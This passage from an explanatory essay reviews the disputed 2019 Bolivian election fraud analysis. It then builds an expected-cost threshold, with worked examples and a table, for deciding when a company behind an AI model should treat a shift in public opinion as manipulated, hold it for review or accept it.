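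Other allegations don't depend on the order of the count. Escobari and Hoover cited an OAS finding that Morales won over 90% of the vote at 137 ballot boxes in Argentina, and a report that nearly all of about 1,000 photographs of tally sheets differed from the official results. High support among emigrants could have an innocent explanation, but altered tally sheets would be much stronger evidence of fraud. Idrobo and colleagues claim only that the trends can be explained without fraud, not that the election was free of it. Bolivian prosecutors, with help from international experts, later attributed the overnight pause to technical errors.

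The political consequences came much faster than the corrections. On 10 November the OAS published its preliminary audit, and Morales agreed to a new election. Hours later, the heads of the army and police asked him to resign, and he fled to Mexico. His candidacy had already divided the country, so the fraud allegations were not the only cause of his fall, but his opponents cited the OAS when they demanded his resignation. Security forces killed 20 of his supporters in two incidents within a week of an interim government taking power. Idrobo and colleagues posted their paper online in July 2020, nearly eight months after he resigned. That October his former economy minister, Luis Arce, won the new election in the first round with 55.1% of the vote.

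Idrobo and colleagues recommend that election observers decide in advance when they will use statistics, have someone review the analysis, and publish their data and code with the report. A company that monitors public opinion could do the same before it accuses anyone of manipulation. The OAS's sorting mistake was easy to find once other people could see the code.

### What each mistake costs

When a detector wrongly labels real opinions as manipulation, the company may discard them. A political movement may struggle to recover from a false accusation that its supporters are bots. If people rightly want emergency measures during an epidemic, a false alarm could delay them until it is too late.

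The opposite mistake is to act on a preference that someone faked or that people will soon abandon. The damage may be permanent, as with data gathered through surveillance, and a successful manipulation campaign might encourage others.

The harm from each kind of error determines how suspicious the company should be. Let p be the probability that following the shift would be a mistake, because someone engineered the shift or because it will soon pass. C_miss is the harm from following such a shift, and C_false is the harm from rejecting a sound one.

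If the company follows the shift, its expected cost is p × C_miss. If it rejects the shift, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Rejecting is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold is 50% only if the two mistakes are equally harmful. Botometer's usual cut-off of 0.5 would therefore suit few real decisions, even if its scores were accurate probabilities.

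### A reversible and an irreversible change

Suppose the attack has also made people want the assistant to put safety advice at the top of its travel answers. If that wish proves temporary, the company can remove the advice the next day, so C_miss might be 2 on a common scale. Ignoring a sound request would annoy people and leave some of them less safe, so C_false might be 6. The company should treat the shift as suspect only if p exceeds 6/8, or 75%.

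For bulk surveillance, suppose C_miss is 90, because the harm is permanent, and C_false is 10. The threshold is then 10/100, or 10%. If the company puts p at 30% for both shifts, it should accept the travel advice but not the surveillance, because the costs of error differ.

The company can use this rule if it knows only the ratio of C_miss to C_false. When p is 30%, rejecting does less expected harm if C_miss is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times C_false. People who disagree about whether permanent surveillance is 9 or 50 times worse than a missed opportunity can still agree to reject, because both ratios are above 2.3.

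A false alarm can also cause irreversible harm. If rejecting a sound shift during an epidemic would lead to deaths, and following a mistaken one would mean a few weeks of unnecessary inconvenience, C_false might be 90 and C_miss 10. The company should then follow the shift unless it is at least 90% sure the shift is mistaken.

### Responses between acceptance and rejection

The company can wait before accepting or rejecting a shift. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for a similar problem in computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

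The company could keep the old rule for a few weeks and survey people again, or it could allow a limited measure that expires automatically. A limited measure on surveillance might let the company help only with court-approved requests about named suspects, and expire after 12 weeks.

The table compares expected losses when p is 30%, using invented assumptions. Holding causes a loss of one fifth of C_false if the shift is sound. The second survey exposes 90% of mistaken shifts but also wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. The temporary measure provides 70% of the full change's benefit and causes a tenth of its harm.

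| Response | Travel advice (reversible) | Bulk surveillance (irreversible) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept at once | 0.6 | 27.0 |
| Reject | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Hold and survey again | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Allow a limited, temporary measure | 1.3 | 4.8 |

For the travel advice, accepting at once has the lowest cost, so even a short investigation would be wasteful. For surveillance, both intermediate responses have a lower cost than rejection, because rejecting a sound shift incurs the full C_false, while holding usually incurs only the cost of a delay.

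This advantage depends on how many mistaken shifts the second survey exposes. If it exposed only 80%, holding would be slightly worse than rejecting. Repeating the original question might expose even fewer, because a campaign's effects can last for weeks. The company would do better to use the time to check where the answers came from, correct any false claims and ask the same people again. Holding is also a poor choice in an emergency, when a few weeks' delay may do as much harm as rejection.

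The temporary measure has to be limited in scope as well as brief. If the assistant helped with bulk surveillance for 12 weeks, the government would still have the data after the permission expired. The company should also make the measure lapse unless people renew it, because otherwise it may stay in place after the fear has passed.
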